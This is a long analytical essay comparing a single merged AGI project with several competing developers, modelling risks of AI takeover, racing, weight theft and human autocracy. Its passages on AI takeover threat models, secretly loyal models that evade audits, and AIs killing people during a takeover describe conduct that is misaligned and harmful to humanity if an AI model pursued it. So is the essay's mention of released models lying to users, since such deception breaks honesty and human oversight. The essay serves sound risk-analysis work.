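Four projects have four chances to go wrong. Suppose that each has a 5% chance of building a system that takes over, that one such system is enough, and that the projects' failures are independent. All four avoid a takeover with probability 0.95⁴, or 81.5%, so a₀ is 18.5%. A single project with the same 5% risk would remove 13.5 points. With n projects that each have a risk of p, the general formula is:

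a₀ = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The result depends heavily on whether the projects' risks are independent. Developers use similar designs and data, hire from one another and read the same research. If there is a 5% chance that the standard training method produces an AI that takes over, four projects using it will all succeed or all fail. Takeover risk is then 5% however many projects there are, and merging them doesn't reduce it.

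The truth probably lies in between, because nobody knows how hard alignment is. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it is hard, in which case each project fails half the time, and a 90% chance that it is easy, in which case none fails. Each project's individual risk is still 5%.

| Number of projects | Independent failures | Shared uncertainty about difficulty | Identical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
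| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 7.5% | 5% |
| 4 | 18.5% | 9.4% | 5% |
| 6 | 26.5% | 9.8% | 5% |

Going from four projects to one cuts takeover risk by 13.5 points if failures are independent but by 4.4 points under shared uncertainty, although each project has a 5% risk in both cases. In the standard example, where autocracy risk rises from 10% to 25% and r is 0.5, the break-even formula requires a cut of about 7 points with independent failures (a₀ = 18.5%) and nearly 8 with shared uncertainty (a₀ = 9.4%). A single project is therefore justified in this example if failures are independent, but not under shared uncertainty.

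The table also gives some support for preferring a few developers to one. If failures are independent, going from six projects to two removes 16.7 percentage points of takeover risk, and going from two to one removes only 4.8 more, so most of the safety gain doesn't require a monopoly. With shared uncertainty, going from two projects to one removes more risk than going from six to two, though neither step removes much.

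Growiec and Prettner expect one AI system to dominate the others even if several developers start together, because anyone can copy software at almost no cost and an intelligence explosion would widen any small lead. If they are right, only the leader's risk matters, so merging projects would help by making the leader more careful, but not by reducing the number of attempts.

### Whether one careless project spoils the rest

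The count of attempts also rests on the assumption that a single failure is enough to cause a takeover. Readers of Hadshar and Davidson's note debated this with Davidson in the comments. One compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that holds aligned and misaligned systems. The commenter argued that a bad draw does more harm than a good draw does good, because people are easy to kill or extort, and killing them takes fewer resources than protecting them. On this view, an aligned system that arrives three months before a misaligned one would add little safety, and the defences that would work, such as controlling who may use advanced computing hardware, amount to centralisation anyway.

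Davidson answered that one careful project might make the others safe. It could find and share a way to align powerful systems, produce convincing evidence that standard training creates power-seeking systems, or develop safety practices that rivals could afford to copy. The commenter estimated that these achievements, if they happened, would have a 75%, 30% and 20% chance respectively of meaningfully changing the risk. He doubted that companies would give valuable methods to competitors.

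Davidson's example shows how much this disagreement matters. He compared five projects, two of which solve alignment, with one project that has a two-in-five chance of solving it. Suppose each of the five has an independent 40% chance. If one failure is enough to cause a takeover, all five must succeed to avoid it, which happens about 1% of the time, so takeover risk is 99%. If one success is enough to prevent a takeover, the risk is the chance that all five fail, which is 7.8%. A single project has a 60% risk in either case. Merging the projects therefore lowers the risk by 39 percentage points if one failure causes a takeover, and raises it by 52 if one success prevents it.

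Intermediate cases are more realistic. In the example of four independent projects with a 5% risk each, the aligned systems of the other three might sometimes stop a rogue one. They would have to stop about three rogue systems in four for the four projects to be as safe as one, which would be hard if attack is easier than defence. But a misaligned system from a single project would have no rivals to resist it, and another commenter was more worried about that case than about a misaligned system surrounded by powerful aligned ones.

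Davidson thought that the careful project's influence is the larger effect by a wide margin for now, but that this could easily reverse once AI can design weapons that could end the world. He and the commenter returned to the subject in 2025, after several companies had released models that plainly lied to users. The commenter took this as modest evidence that customers will accept misaligned systems if they are capable enough, and said he had switched to such models himself. Davidson agreed, though he doubted that an ordinary government-led project would do much better. He still thought two projects were probably better than either one or six.

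The idea of a careful leader is older than their exchange. *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* lists "successful-but-careful AI projects" among four ways to reduce risk, and calls this approach highly controversial because many people in the field assume such projects do net harm by speeding up the race.

### Racing

Competition can also raise each project's own risk by rewarding developers who skip precautions. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), where several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own safe victory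 at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

Consider n teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth e × s to it, so the gain per unit of safety given up is es/μ. The cost is that its AI becomes less safe in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the two are equal:

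s = μ / (ne), up to a maximum of 1

If μ and e are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half and face a 50% chance of disaster, while four teams choose one quarter and face a 75% chance. If e is 0.5, two teams take full precautions and four choose one half. Large differences in capability also make teams more cautious, as low enmity does, because skipping precautions then rarely changes who wins. A lone team has no rivals, so it always takes full precautions.

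Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the race is more dangerous when every team knows the others' capabilities, because the leading team then chooses only as much safety as its lead allows, which is the lead divided by e. With two teams, and μ and e again equal to 1, the average chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%.

The model overstates how much risk a single project could remove, because it assumes that any team can choose maximum safety. Nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligent system safe, even by working slowly, so a lone developer would still face the risk that comes from not knowing how. Forethought adds that teams inside one project could still race each other. In the model, regulation could also replace a merger, since a rule setting a minimum s for every developer would have much the same effect.

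A single team is safest in the model, but adding more teams to a race does not always raise the risk. If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', its equilibrium safety level is its capability divided by 1 + (n − 1)e, where n is the number of teams and e is their enmity. At a low enmity of 0.1 and a μ of 1, the chance of disaster is 39% with two teams and 37.5% with three, because the strongest of three teams tends to be more capable than the stronger of two and so can take more care.

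In a later model, from *To Regulate or Not* (Han et al., 2020), the outcome depends on the length of the race. When dominance is close, developers who ignore safety win, at a cost to everyone else. When it is further off, the result depends on how risky the shortcuts are, and under some conditions society would do better if developers took more risks. Kokotajlo expects AI research to be fully automated by the end of 2028, which would put developers in the short, dangerous kind of race. Anyone who expects AGI to take decades has less reason to merge developers to reduce takeover risk.

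### Competition and safety promises since 2025

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training unilaterally if its safeguards fell short, partly because it thought that stopping alone would achieve little while competitors carried on. These changes are close to what the race model predicts, and they also support the case for common rules, since each company was objecting to restraint that its rivals did not share.

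Growiec and Prettner point out that company leaders who admit to a risk of 10–25% have kept developing AI at full speed, which is evidence of the same pressure. These leaders might do so because they think the benefits justify the risk, or because they expect someone less careful to build the system if they stop.

Companies do sometimes hold back models voluntarily, as Anthropic did with Mythos in 2026. On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, forecasters who expect early government restrictions took this decision as a sign that AI had reached dangerous capabilities, while those who expect late restrictions argued that voluntary restraint makes state action less necessary. Hadshar and Davidson's hope that competition will improve safety depends on such decisions, and on customers being able to tell which products are safer. Customers can see when a model lies about its work but not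 when it is waiting for a chance to take over, so the market rewards the less important kind of safety more reliably.

No source measures how much safety effort a merger would add. Competition has clearly weakened some safety promises, but nobody can say how much lower takeover risk would be if those promises had held.

### Time to pause

A project without close rivals could stop when its systems become dangerous. How much takeover risk that would remove depends on how long alignment takes. Kokotajlo thinks a few months would probably be too short. Developers may have to halt several times on the way to superintelligence and retrain systems with different designs, and each new method brings new ways to fail. Safety measures may also slow development directly, for example by making training runs longer. He expects alignment to take more than a year, and he isn't sure a decade would be enough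 if only humans did the research.

If he is right, a single project would mostly waste a lead of several months. The same lead could be decisive if alignment needs only one more round of careful testing. Estimates of Δa therefore depend on how much work alignment still needs, a technical question that can't be answered from the number of developers.

Rodriguez and Cox also report that Kokotajlo gives the AI Futures Project's preferred plan, the deal between the United States and China that slows everyone down, about a 15% chance of ending in total catastrophe. That figure is not directly comparable with his view that a takeover is more likely than not at present, but the gap suggests a reduction of 35 percentage points or more. Almost none of that reduction would come from having a single project. The AI Futures Project's scenario delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and Axios' *First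 look* (2026) describes the plan as spreading power across more companies and countries. Someone who accepts Kokotajlo's numbers should attribute to a single project only the part of the reduction that the deal could not achieve with several projects. The authors give the deal, or something like it, only a 5–20% chance of happening, so a single project might still be the more realistic way to gain some time.

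If a pause collapses, the race that follows would be faster than the one it interrupted. Computing power keeps growing while research stands still, so developers could resume with ten or a hundred times as much of it. Under Kokotajlo's plan, the parties would address this by destroying data centres built after the deal if it breaks down. A national project that paused alone would have no comparable arrangement with its foreign rivals.

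Some researchers think extra time would not be enough. The blogger Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expects people working with AI on alignment to settle on wrong answers and prefers a complete halt. If each project had a 90% chance of failure, takeover would be almost certain with four independent projects and still 90% likely with one. On Soares's view, a single project would be useful mainly because a government could order it to stop.

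### Guarding the models

Theft of a model's weights raises takeover risk because it adds a developer, who can continue training the model without the original project's precautions. It also erases much of the leader's lead, which brings back the pressure to race. Stolen models make misuse easier too, which is a separate harm from takeover.

One commenter on Forethought's note used made-up numbers to illustrate the effect of merging. In the example, attackers have a 50% chance of stealing from a single project. With three projects they must divide their effort, so their chance of stealing from each one falls to 33%, but the chance that at least one theft succeeds rises to 1 − 0.67³, or 70%. Attackers can succeed against a company with poor security even if the other two have good security.

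Hadshar and Davidson accept that a single project would be harder to steal from, but foreign governments might attack it earlier and with more force, before its defences were ready. Every employee and building is also a possible way in, so a project larger than all the companies it replaced could be easier to penetrate. Governments could also require strong security from several companies without merging them. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that merging is more likely to keep models from weaker thieves than from China, which has the skill to succeed and would have more reason to try.

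Comparing a merged project with several separate ones at the same date can mislead, because if the merged project advances faster, the models it has to protect will be more dangerous. Another commenter suggested comparing them when their models are equally capable. That may mean comparing a single project in one year with several projects in a later year, when they have had more time to improve their security.

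### China's response

A single Western project would leave Chinese developers outside it, so the number of attempts would not fall to one. With four Western projects and one Chinese project, each with an independent 5% risk, takeover risk is 22.6% before the Western projects merge and 9.8% after, a cut of 12.9 points. With shared uncertainty about the difficulty of alignment, the same merger lowers the risk only from 9.7% to 7.5%, a cut of 2.2 points.

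China might also take more risks in response. In the independent case, the Chinese project's own risk would have to rise from 5% to 18.5% to cancel the benefit. In the other case, the benefit is much smaller, and a smaller rise would cancel it if the new risks came from haste and not from the difficulty of alignment.

Pooling Western computing power might speed up the leading project, and a longer lead would leave more time to slow down later. But Forethought lists reasons the lead might shrink instead. China could centralise too, and might be better at it. A merged project would lose the variety of ideas that separate companies produce. China could also try to obstruct the project, for instance by blockading Taiwan, which makes most advanced AI chips. Even with a long lead, a government that had justified the merger by the need to beat China would find it politically hard to pause at the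 critical moment.

Kokotajlo is more optimistic about slowing down. He believes Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones. He therefore proposes that the United States first regulate its own companies, then invite China to match it. His argument supports domestic restraint, but a single project is only one form of that restraint.

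National security officials may be less committed to the race than this picture suggests. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a majority of the national security experts surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate to keep pursuing global AI leadership. Some respondents were former senior officials, so their answers do not show what a serving government would do.

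### Secrecy and management

A single project run with the government would probably be secret. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (April 2025), Kokotajlo objected that secrecy would leave the alignment of the most dangerous systems to a small group inside the developer. Outside scientists could not help with that work or notice mistakes, and no rival company would be left to expose them. His plan would keep private little more than customers' conversations with the systems.

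The race model implies the opposite, since teams that can see each other's progress take more risks. But that result concerns knowing how close a competitor is, whereas sharing methods of testing for deception helps every team to test for it. A single project would have no domestic competitor, which would remove the strongest reason for secrecy towards other Western researchers, but it would still need to hide its work from China.

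Bureaucracy has a similarly mixed effect. A slow project would give researchers more time with each new system, which lowers takeover risk if foreign rivals slow down too. Commenters on the note disagreed about whether history shows that centralising research slows it. One argued that nuclear fusion research slowed greatly after funding became concentrated on a single design, and another replied that the lack of better magnets and materials had held fusion back. The Manhattan Project is a poor comparison because the West had done hardly any work on the bomb for it to centralise.

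Who runs the project could matter more than how fast it moves. Several commenters feared that a president would appoint someone who did not understand the danger. If such a leader made the project's risk 10%, double each company's 5%, it would still be much lower than the 18.5% for four companies with independent risks, but slightly higher than the 9.4% for four companies that share the same uncertainty about alignment. In the second case, Δa would be negative, and the project would also add to the chance of autocracy.

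## How much autocracy risk a single project could add

A single project adds autocracy risk to the extent that c₁ exceeds c₀, so any estimate has to begin with c₀, the probability of autocracy when several developers compete. Researchers have surveyed thousands of people about AI takeover and extinction, but only a few individuals have published a probability of lasting human autocracy. None of them has given separate figures for several projects and a single project.

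### Estimates of lasting autocracy

The economist Bryan Caplan made an early estimate in his chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), giving a 5% probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. He called the figure guesswork but argued that explicit numbers make disagreements clearer.

Caplan reasons from how past totalitarian regimes ended. Foreign armies destroyed some of them. Others softened after a dictator died, because his successors had lost faith in the system and could see that freer countries were richer. A regime can hide that comparison by closing its borders, but then its economy and science stagnate and it falls behind its rivals. A world government would have no rivals, so it could stay closed without falling behind. Caplan's estimate therefore drops to 0.1% if the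 number of independent countries does not fall, and rises to 25% if it falls to one. Together with his overall estimate, these figures imply that he gave world government at most about a 20% chance.

He also warned that exaggerated fears of catastrophe could lead to a world government. He accepted that a small probability of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is doomed without drastic action, but he thought people usually overrate the need for such action. In a post on Econlib, an economics website, he added that he had never lost a night's sleep over the danger.

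80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* puts the risk of perpetual totalitarianism much lower than 5%, since most long-lasting regimes would end eventually. This may not contradict Caplan's estimate, which requires totalitarianism to last only a thousand years. His estimate also excludes some forms of human autocracy. A ruler who answered to nobody but left people's private lives alone would be an autocrat but not a totalitarian.

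Caplan gave AI almost no role. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who co-edited the book, suggested to him that a country with a breakthrough in AI could use it to subjugate the others. Caplan replied in a footnote that modern communications would spread the breakthrough before its discoverer could do so. If his 5% is spread evenly over the thousand years, it comes to about 0.15% per thirty years.

Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the next 30 years at about 10%, more than sixty times as high, in a podcast interview, *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* (The Cognitive Revolution, 2025). Much of the gap probably comes from the point in Caplan's footnote, since anyone who expects an intelligence explosion expects the leader to pull away faster than others can copy it. The table adds two estimates mentioned earlier, from the forecaster nonplus and from Forethought's note on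 short timelines.

| Source | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Caplan, in Bostrom and Cirkovic | A world totalitarian government emerges within 1,000 years and lasts at least 1,000 | 5% |
| Davidson, on The Cognitive Revolution | An AI-enabled coup within 30 years | About 10% |
| Forethought's note on short timelines | Extreme power concentration, given no AI takeover | 13.5–25% |
| nonplus | Fewer than 25 people control the future, given superintelligence this century and solved alignment | About 23% |

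Davidson's figure needs several adjustments before it can serve as c₀. It is not conditional on avoiding AI takeover, so a reader who puts takeover risk at 20% should divide it by 0.8, which gives 12.5%. A coup in one country also might not produce a world autocrat. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a coup in the country that leads in AI could eventually bring control of the rest of the world, but that other states could prevent a lasting regime if they kept their independence. If half of such coups led to lasting global power, 12.5% would become about 6%. Autocracy could also arise without a coup, through wealth or manipulation, which would raise the estimate.

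The figure also averages over futures with one project and futures with several. Someone who thinks a single project has a 20% chance of happening and would double the risk should reduce an overall estimate of 12.5% to a c₀ of about 10.4%.

Historical base rates suggest a lower number. 80,000 Hours reports that democracies rarely slide all the way into dictatorship and that mature democracies almost never have coups. Davidson and colleagues add that coups tend to happen in countries that mix democracy with autocracy. Neither source gives a yearly rate, and one would be of limited use, because mature democracies are protected partly by soldiers who would refuse to take part in a coup. But ten soldiers carried out Ghana's 1981 coup, and 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967. Such small plots work when everyone else stays out of the way, and an AI adviser with superhuman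 skill at strategy and persuasion could help arrange that.

Rose Hadshar, who wrote 80,000 Hours' overview of the subject, considers the probability of extreme power concentration high enough to be very concerning but gives no number. Any c₀ from 5% to 25% fits the published figures. The lower half of that range deserves some weight, since most people who estimate this risk do so because it worries them.

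### Why obedient AI makes autocracy possible

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that an aligned AI system will pursue malicious or thoughtless goals if its users have them. If the system is powerful enough to dominate humanity, its controllers could take over however they like, for instance by manipulating the public into accepting them as leaders. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think it plausible that no human can be trusted with so much power.

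Solving alignment would also embolden people who want to seize power. Anyone who suspects that the AI might turn on its users has a reason to hold back, and 80,000 Hours lists this fear among the reasons why power might stay distributed. A single project that produced convincing evidence of alignment would remove that fear. If the project's main benefit is better alignment, c₁ could be highest in the futures where that benefit appears.

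To attempt a coup, a plotter needs only to believe that the AI is obedient. A commenter on the LessWrong post of *AI-enabled coups* argued that a human coup attempt would make it very easy for a misaligned AI to seize power for itself, because the plotters would have to trust the AI and could not easily use other people to control it. If so, a project that encourages coup attempts raises a₁ as well as c₁.

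Instead of training AI systems to obey a leader, developers could train them to follow the law and to refuse to help with a coup, as Davidson and colleagues recommend. But laws, instructions and ethical norms can conflict, and an AI system may lack the context to judge whether an order is legal. People can also feed it false information about recent events. Davidson and colleagues imagine an army that buys robot soldiers in a hurry and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, without specifying which comes first. Some of those robots would carry out an illegal order. The choice of target therefore affects c₁ at least as much as the quality of the training does, and a single project would make that choice once for everyone.

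### What a project could do without rivals

Rival developers make it harder to hide a secret loyalty in an AI system. An AI with a secret loyalty appears to serve the institution that uses it while working for someone else. A chief executive could order an AI research workforce to build such a loyalty into the next generation of systems. Each generation could then build it into the next, until governments and armies were using secretly loyal systems. Researchers have already trained models that hide an objective, though the deception is basic and easy to detect.

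Detection might keep up as these methods improve, since planting a loyalty may require unusual training data that an auditor could find. But the auditor needs access to that data, as well as AI tools about as strong as the system being audited. Davidson and colleagues argue that if one project were far ahead, no outsider would have such tools, and the project's own AI auditors might share the hidden loyalty. In one of their invented scenarios, the head of a US government project replaces its researchers with AI that answers only to him and has it plant the same loyalty in every successor. Outside security tests find nothing, and he eventually orders combat robots to surround the White House.

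With several projects, a government could buy from more than one supplier and have each supplier's systems monitor the others'. A plot inside one company would then compromise only part of the army. A single project would supply every system, so one hidden loyalty or security flaw would affect them all.

A monopolist has less reason to sell its best models, as Hadshar and Davidson point out, and this matters more if AI progress speeds up. Developers already use models internally for months before release. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that better software alone will bring three years of progress, at the recent pace, in the first four months after AI research is fully automated. A four-month delay in release would then leave the public about as far behind as GPT-2, a 2019 model that wrote fluent but unreliable text, was behind ChatGPT.

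Access could narrow inside the project too. Employees need powerful models to do their jobs, but once AI systems can do AI research, the project no longer needs most of those employees. Senior leaders could demand unmonitored use of the strongest systems, citing secrecy or productivity. They would also decide how to divide the computing power, which affects how capable a model is even after training. OpenAI's o1 model's score on a mathematics contest rose from about 20% to 80% when it had more computing power for each problem. Two people with access to the same model could therefore have very unequal capabilities.

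A government can usually restrain a private company. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) notes that the government has far more physical force than the company, can monitor it, and can take it over if it becomes too powerful. If the government owns the project, the officials who would have restrained it are running it instead. The project can also use the state's other resources, and a president who wants personally loyal AI has only one organisation to pressure.

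Forethought prefers a government-led project to a private monopoly. It expects a company's AGI to obey either the chief executive, which would make autocracy likely, or the company's governance, which was never designed to restrain political power. It also prefers a multilateral project to a national one, because if one member government turned authoritarian, the others could resist. An autocracy estimate for "a single project" thus covers arrangements with very different risks.

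### A project that becomes a world government

Forethought's note also describes how the first AGI project could end up governing the world without planning to. Its leaders must decide which rules the AGI will follow and who settles unclear cases, and the obvious default is to give the project's own board final authority. If the AGI then leads quickly to superintelligence, the project could automate most of the economy, disarm other militaries and stop rivals from building anything similar. After that, other people would have power only if the project chose to share it.

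How likely a single project is to become a world government depends on how fast the intelligence explosion is, how long it lasts, and how much of it the project can carry out without outside help. Foreign governments might force the project to share its models by threatening war or by withholding the components needed to make advanced chips. A multilateral project that included the whole chip supply chain would be less vulnerable to those threats and so more likely to become a world government, though that government would be less likely to be an autocracy.

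Caplan's estimates give a rough idea of the size of the effect. He puts the risk of totalitarianism at 25% under a world government and 0.1% otherwise. If a single project had a 40% chance of becoming a world government, and several projects had a 10% chance of producing one between them, the overall risk would be 10.1% with a single project and 2.6% with several, a difference of 7.5 percentage points. The 40% and 10% are invented, and the 25% may be too low here because Caplan assumed that any world government would begin democratically. One that began under a chief executive or a single president would lack that protection.

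### Why the addition could be small

Even if several projects compete at first, one might soon dominate. Rising training costs are forcing out smaller developers, and the first project to automate AI research might get far ahead of the rest. That company would have most of a monopoly's advantages, so c₀ would already include much of the danger that people associate with a single project.

Davidson and colleagues cite data from the research organization Epoch AI in which four groups trained the most expensive models between 2000 and 2020, compared with more than twenty after that. They still think the number at the frontier will probably shrink. Hadshar and Davidson reply that high costs lead to a few projects, not necessarily to one, because two developers can both survive if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train. Regulators could also limit the leader's advantage by requiring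 it to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or to sell the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power. Such rules would lower c₀ and so widen the gap between c₀ and c₁, which strengthens the case for keeping several projects.

Some routes to autocracy depend little on how many developers there are. A head of state could buy military AI from five companies and insist that all of it obey him personally. In a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described another route, in which elections continue but political parties choose their candidates with biased AI systems from large technology companies, voters depend on state handouts, and a few oligarchs make the important decisions. That outcome requires neither a coup nor a monopoly. If such routes account for most of c₀, merging the developers would leave most of the risk unchanged.

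Merging the projects would also reduce the number of people who could attempt a takeover. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung observe that if several people have access to an AGI, any one of them could attempt to subjugate the rest. Suppose that the leaders of each of four projects have an independent 10% chance of attempting a takeover, and that an attempt succeeds 20% of the time when rivals can resist. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁴, or 7.8%. If the leaders of a single project also had a 10% chance of attempting a takeover, they would have to succeed nearly 80% of the time to pose the same risk.

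It is uncertain whether rivals would prevent three quarters of otherwise successful takeovers, but the calculation probably overstates the advantage of a single project. Leading the project would attract people who want power, and an easy opportunity would tempt others who would not otherwise have tried. If its leaders had a 30% chance of attempting a takeover, a 26% success rate would make the risk equal to that from all four companies combined.

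### Safeguards and how long they would last

A charter could restore some of the safeguards that a merger removes. Davidson and colleagues recommend avoiding centralisation unless other risks make it necessary. If it happens, they want Congress, the courts and preferably allied governments to oversee the project, with rules against using AI for personal or party advantage. Forethought's Hadshar and Davidson suggest a narrower project that does only the initial large-scale training and the safety testing, then shares models close to its best with private companies that adapt and sell them. The charter could also require the legislature to approve senior appointments and forbid the project to lobby, buy advertising or invest in the media.

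Licensed sellers would compete for customers, which would address the problem of public access fairly directly. They would do less about secret loyalties. Their engineers would gain enough experience to notice some problems, but every product would derive from the same underlying model, and so might the tools the engineers used to inspect it. Outside overseers would need their own technical staff and access to the training data, and a charter alone can provide neither.

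Hadshar and Davidson think policies that check a single project's power are easier to reverse than competition. They ask what would stop a project from ignoring those checks once it had enormous power, and they had not seen a plan that came close to answering this. Competition also depends partly on policy, since a government that could scrap a project's charter could also merge the competing companies. But the government would have to do that openly, against owners with money and lawyers, while a project could weaken its own oversight gradually.

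Davidson and colleagues concede that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards, but they expect safeguards to reduce the risk substantially. A leader acting alone cannot cancel oversight by another branch of government, or contract terms that software enforces. People might also never think of seizing power unless an easy opportunity arose. As precedents for restraint, they cite American presidents who declined to seek a third term and the Senate's filibuster, which has survived although a simple majority could abolish it. But those customs lasted while every leader needed other people's cooperation, and a leader who didn't need it would risk far less by breaking a rule. A safeguard is therefore most valuable if it controls how the project trains its AI workforce.

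The estimate of c₁ can include the chance that safeguards last. If a single project has a 10% autocracy risk when its safeguards hold and a 40% risk when they fail, and both outcomes are equally likely, c₁ is 25%, as in the standard example. Lowering c₁ to 15% would require an 83% chance that the safeguards hold.

### How the baseline changes the trade

If power is more likely to concentrate even with several projects, so that c₀ is 20% instead of the standard example's 10%, a c₁ of 25% adds much less risk of autocracy. With several projects, the overall probability of autocracy becomes 80% of 20%, or 16%. With a single project it is still 22.5%, so Δh is 6.5 points instead of 14.5.

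Throughout the table, takeover risk with several projects is 20%. The third column is for a single project that halves that risk, and the fourth gives the smallest cut in takeover risk that would justify a single project at an r of 0.5. The last column gives the highest r at which halving takeover risk would justify the project.

| c₀ | c₁ | Added autocracy risk (Δh) | Least cut in takeover risk at r = 0.5 | Highest r if takeover risk halves |
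|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 14.5 points | 6.9 points | 0.69 |
| 20% | 25% | 6.5 points | 2.3 points | 1.54 |
| 10% | 15% | 5.5 points | 2.2 points | 1.82 |
| 20% | 50% | 29 points | 16 points | 0.34 |

When c₀ is 20% and c₁ is 25%, a single project needs only a third of the reduction in takeover risk that it needs in the standard example. It could then be the better choice even for someone who thinks autocracy is one and a half times as bad as AI takeover. A higher estimate of c₀ favours a single project if c₁ stays the same, because it means competition protects less against autocracy than it seemed to. Good safeguards have almost the same effect when c₀ is 10% (third row).

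But c₁ may rise with c₀. The conditions that make autocracy likely with several projects, such as weak courts or a president who wants loyal AI, would also make a single project more dangerous. In the standard example, centralising multiplies autocracy risk by 2.5. The same multiplier would raise a c₀ of 20% to a c₁ of 50%, and the project would have to cut takeover risk from 20% to 4% to break even at an r of 0.5. A reader who raises c₀ therefore has to decide whether the cause is something a single project would only duplicate, such as one company's runaway lead, or something it would make worse.

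## How much value survives an AI takeover

The standard example sets v_A, the value remaining after an AI takeover, at 0.2. Some value could remain because people might survive, and what the AI systems do afterwards might be worth something even if people don't.

Extinction scores 0 on this scale if it leaves an empty planet, as an asteroid that killed everyone would. Matthew Barnett, a critic of the standard case for AI risk, points out in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024) that misaligned AI would probably leave a civilisation of its own, spreading through space without us. Extinction caused by AI could therefore score above 0 if that civilisation had any worth, or below 0 if it were full of suffering.

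Suppose for now that the value of a future is proportional to the resources that go to good use in it. Write s for the share of resources that people keep after a takeover, and w for the worth of what the AI does with each unit of the rest, where a good human future would score 1. Then:

v_A = s + (1 − s)w

A v_A of 0.2 could describe a takeover that left people a fifth of everything and wasted the rest, or one that left people nothing but in which the AI's own projects were a fifth as valuable as ours would have been.

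### How many people would die

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt guesses that about a quarter of takeovers would cause extinction, meaning that nobody is left alive within 300 years. He also estimates that a takeover would kill about half of the people then alive, on average. He counts some other fates as death, such as having one's mind rewired without informed consent. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

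| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a high fraction of people die, which includes the 15% |
| The AI wants people dead, or drastically changed | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5%, if expansion has not already caused extinction | 25% of people on average, on the same condition |

An AI with total control and no interest in people would build factories and power plants until the oceans boiled, or take the Earth apart for materials. But Greenblatt thinks that moving everyone into shelters would probably delay this expansion by less than a month, and that the AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach because of the delay. Even a very weak motive to keep people alive might therefore be enough for the AI to spare them.

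Greenblatt sees two possible sources of a motive for the AI to spare people. The AI might care about them slightly as a side effect of its training, or someone else, such as an alien civilisation it later meets, might reward it for sparing them. The reward could also come through acausal trade, a hypothetical bargain between parties who never communicate but can predict what the other would do. Greenblatt puts the chance of at least a weak motive at about 85%. He also allows for cases where the motive exists but fails because the AI is impatient, because rival AIs are racing one another, or because the AI never acts on such a minor concern. That leaves about a 70% chance that a weak motive exists and is enough.

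Readers disputed the step from "very cheap" to "likely to happen". Vladimir Nesov's *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025) puts the number of reachable galaxies at about 4 billion, so even a billionth of the reachable universe is about four galaxies, which is still a great deal. One commenter on Greenblatt's notes compared the choice to buying fruit. A shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the budget on apples. An AI with a slight liking for humanity might likewise prefer to use those four galaxies for something else.

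Greenblatt answered that he means a different kind of caring, in which an agent gives up a small share of whatever it has, however much that is. Even fairly utilitarian people, he says, would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. The commenter thought this disposition a poor fit for AI systems trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for outcomes. Current experiments can't settle whether AI systems would acquire it, because that depends on how much weight an AI far more capable than today's would give its weakest preferences.

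The takeover itself may be the more worrying cause of death. An AI only a little smarter than humanity would be vulnerable to missiles, sabotage or a rival AI, and one commenter argued that releasing an engineered virus as soon as robots could run the economy would make every later step safer for it. Greenblatt replied that human coups usually kill few people. Others objected that coup leaders want a population to rule and an AI would not, which seems a good reason to discount the comparison. Greenblatt also argued that an AI gaining power gradually might find mass killing counterproductive, because it would provoke a stronger response when the AI's position was already improving with time. On both views, a weaker AI is more likely to kill people while taking power.

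After the discussion, Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity from about 25% to about 35%. Other estimates are similar. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, wrote in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that a takeover involving billions of deaths was "more like a 50% than a 99% chance".

### Surviving as zoo animals

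Nate Soares agreed with Greenblatt that a rogue superintelligence would permanently ruin the future, and said it would at best leave people as something like zoo animals. He doubted both reasons for expecting people to survive. He thought an AI's weak preference about humans would probably come out distorted, so that something other than living people would satisfy it best. He also thought that an AI storing copies of people to sell to aliens would, in most versions of the story, first do something to those people that most of us would call killing.

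Nesov is more hopeful about human comfort but almost as pessimistic about human power. He expects permanent disempowerment without extinction, provided that AI systems endorse human welfare at least slightly. People could then live very well, because a superintelligence would have no use for them that required mistreating them and could provide for them with few of its resources. But they would lose almost all of the universe. If value is proportional to resources, this outcome is worth practically nothing. Even if the AI left people the whole Milky Way, s would be one part in 4 billion, and v_A would depend entirely on w.

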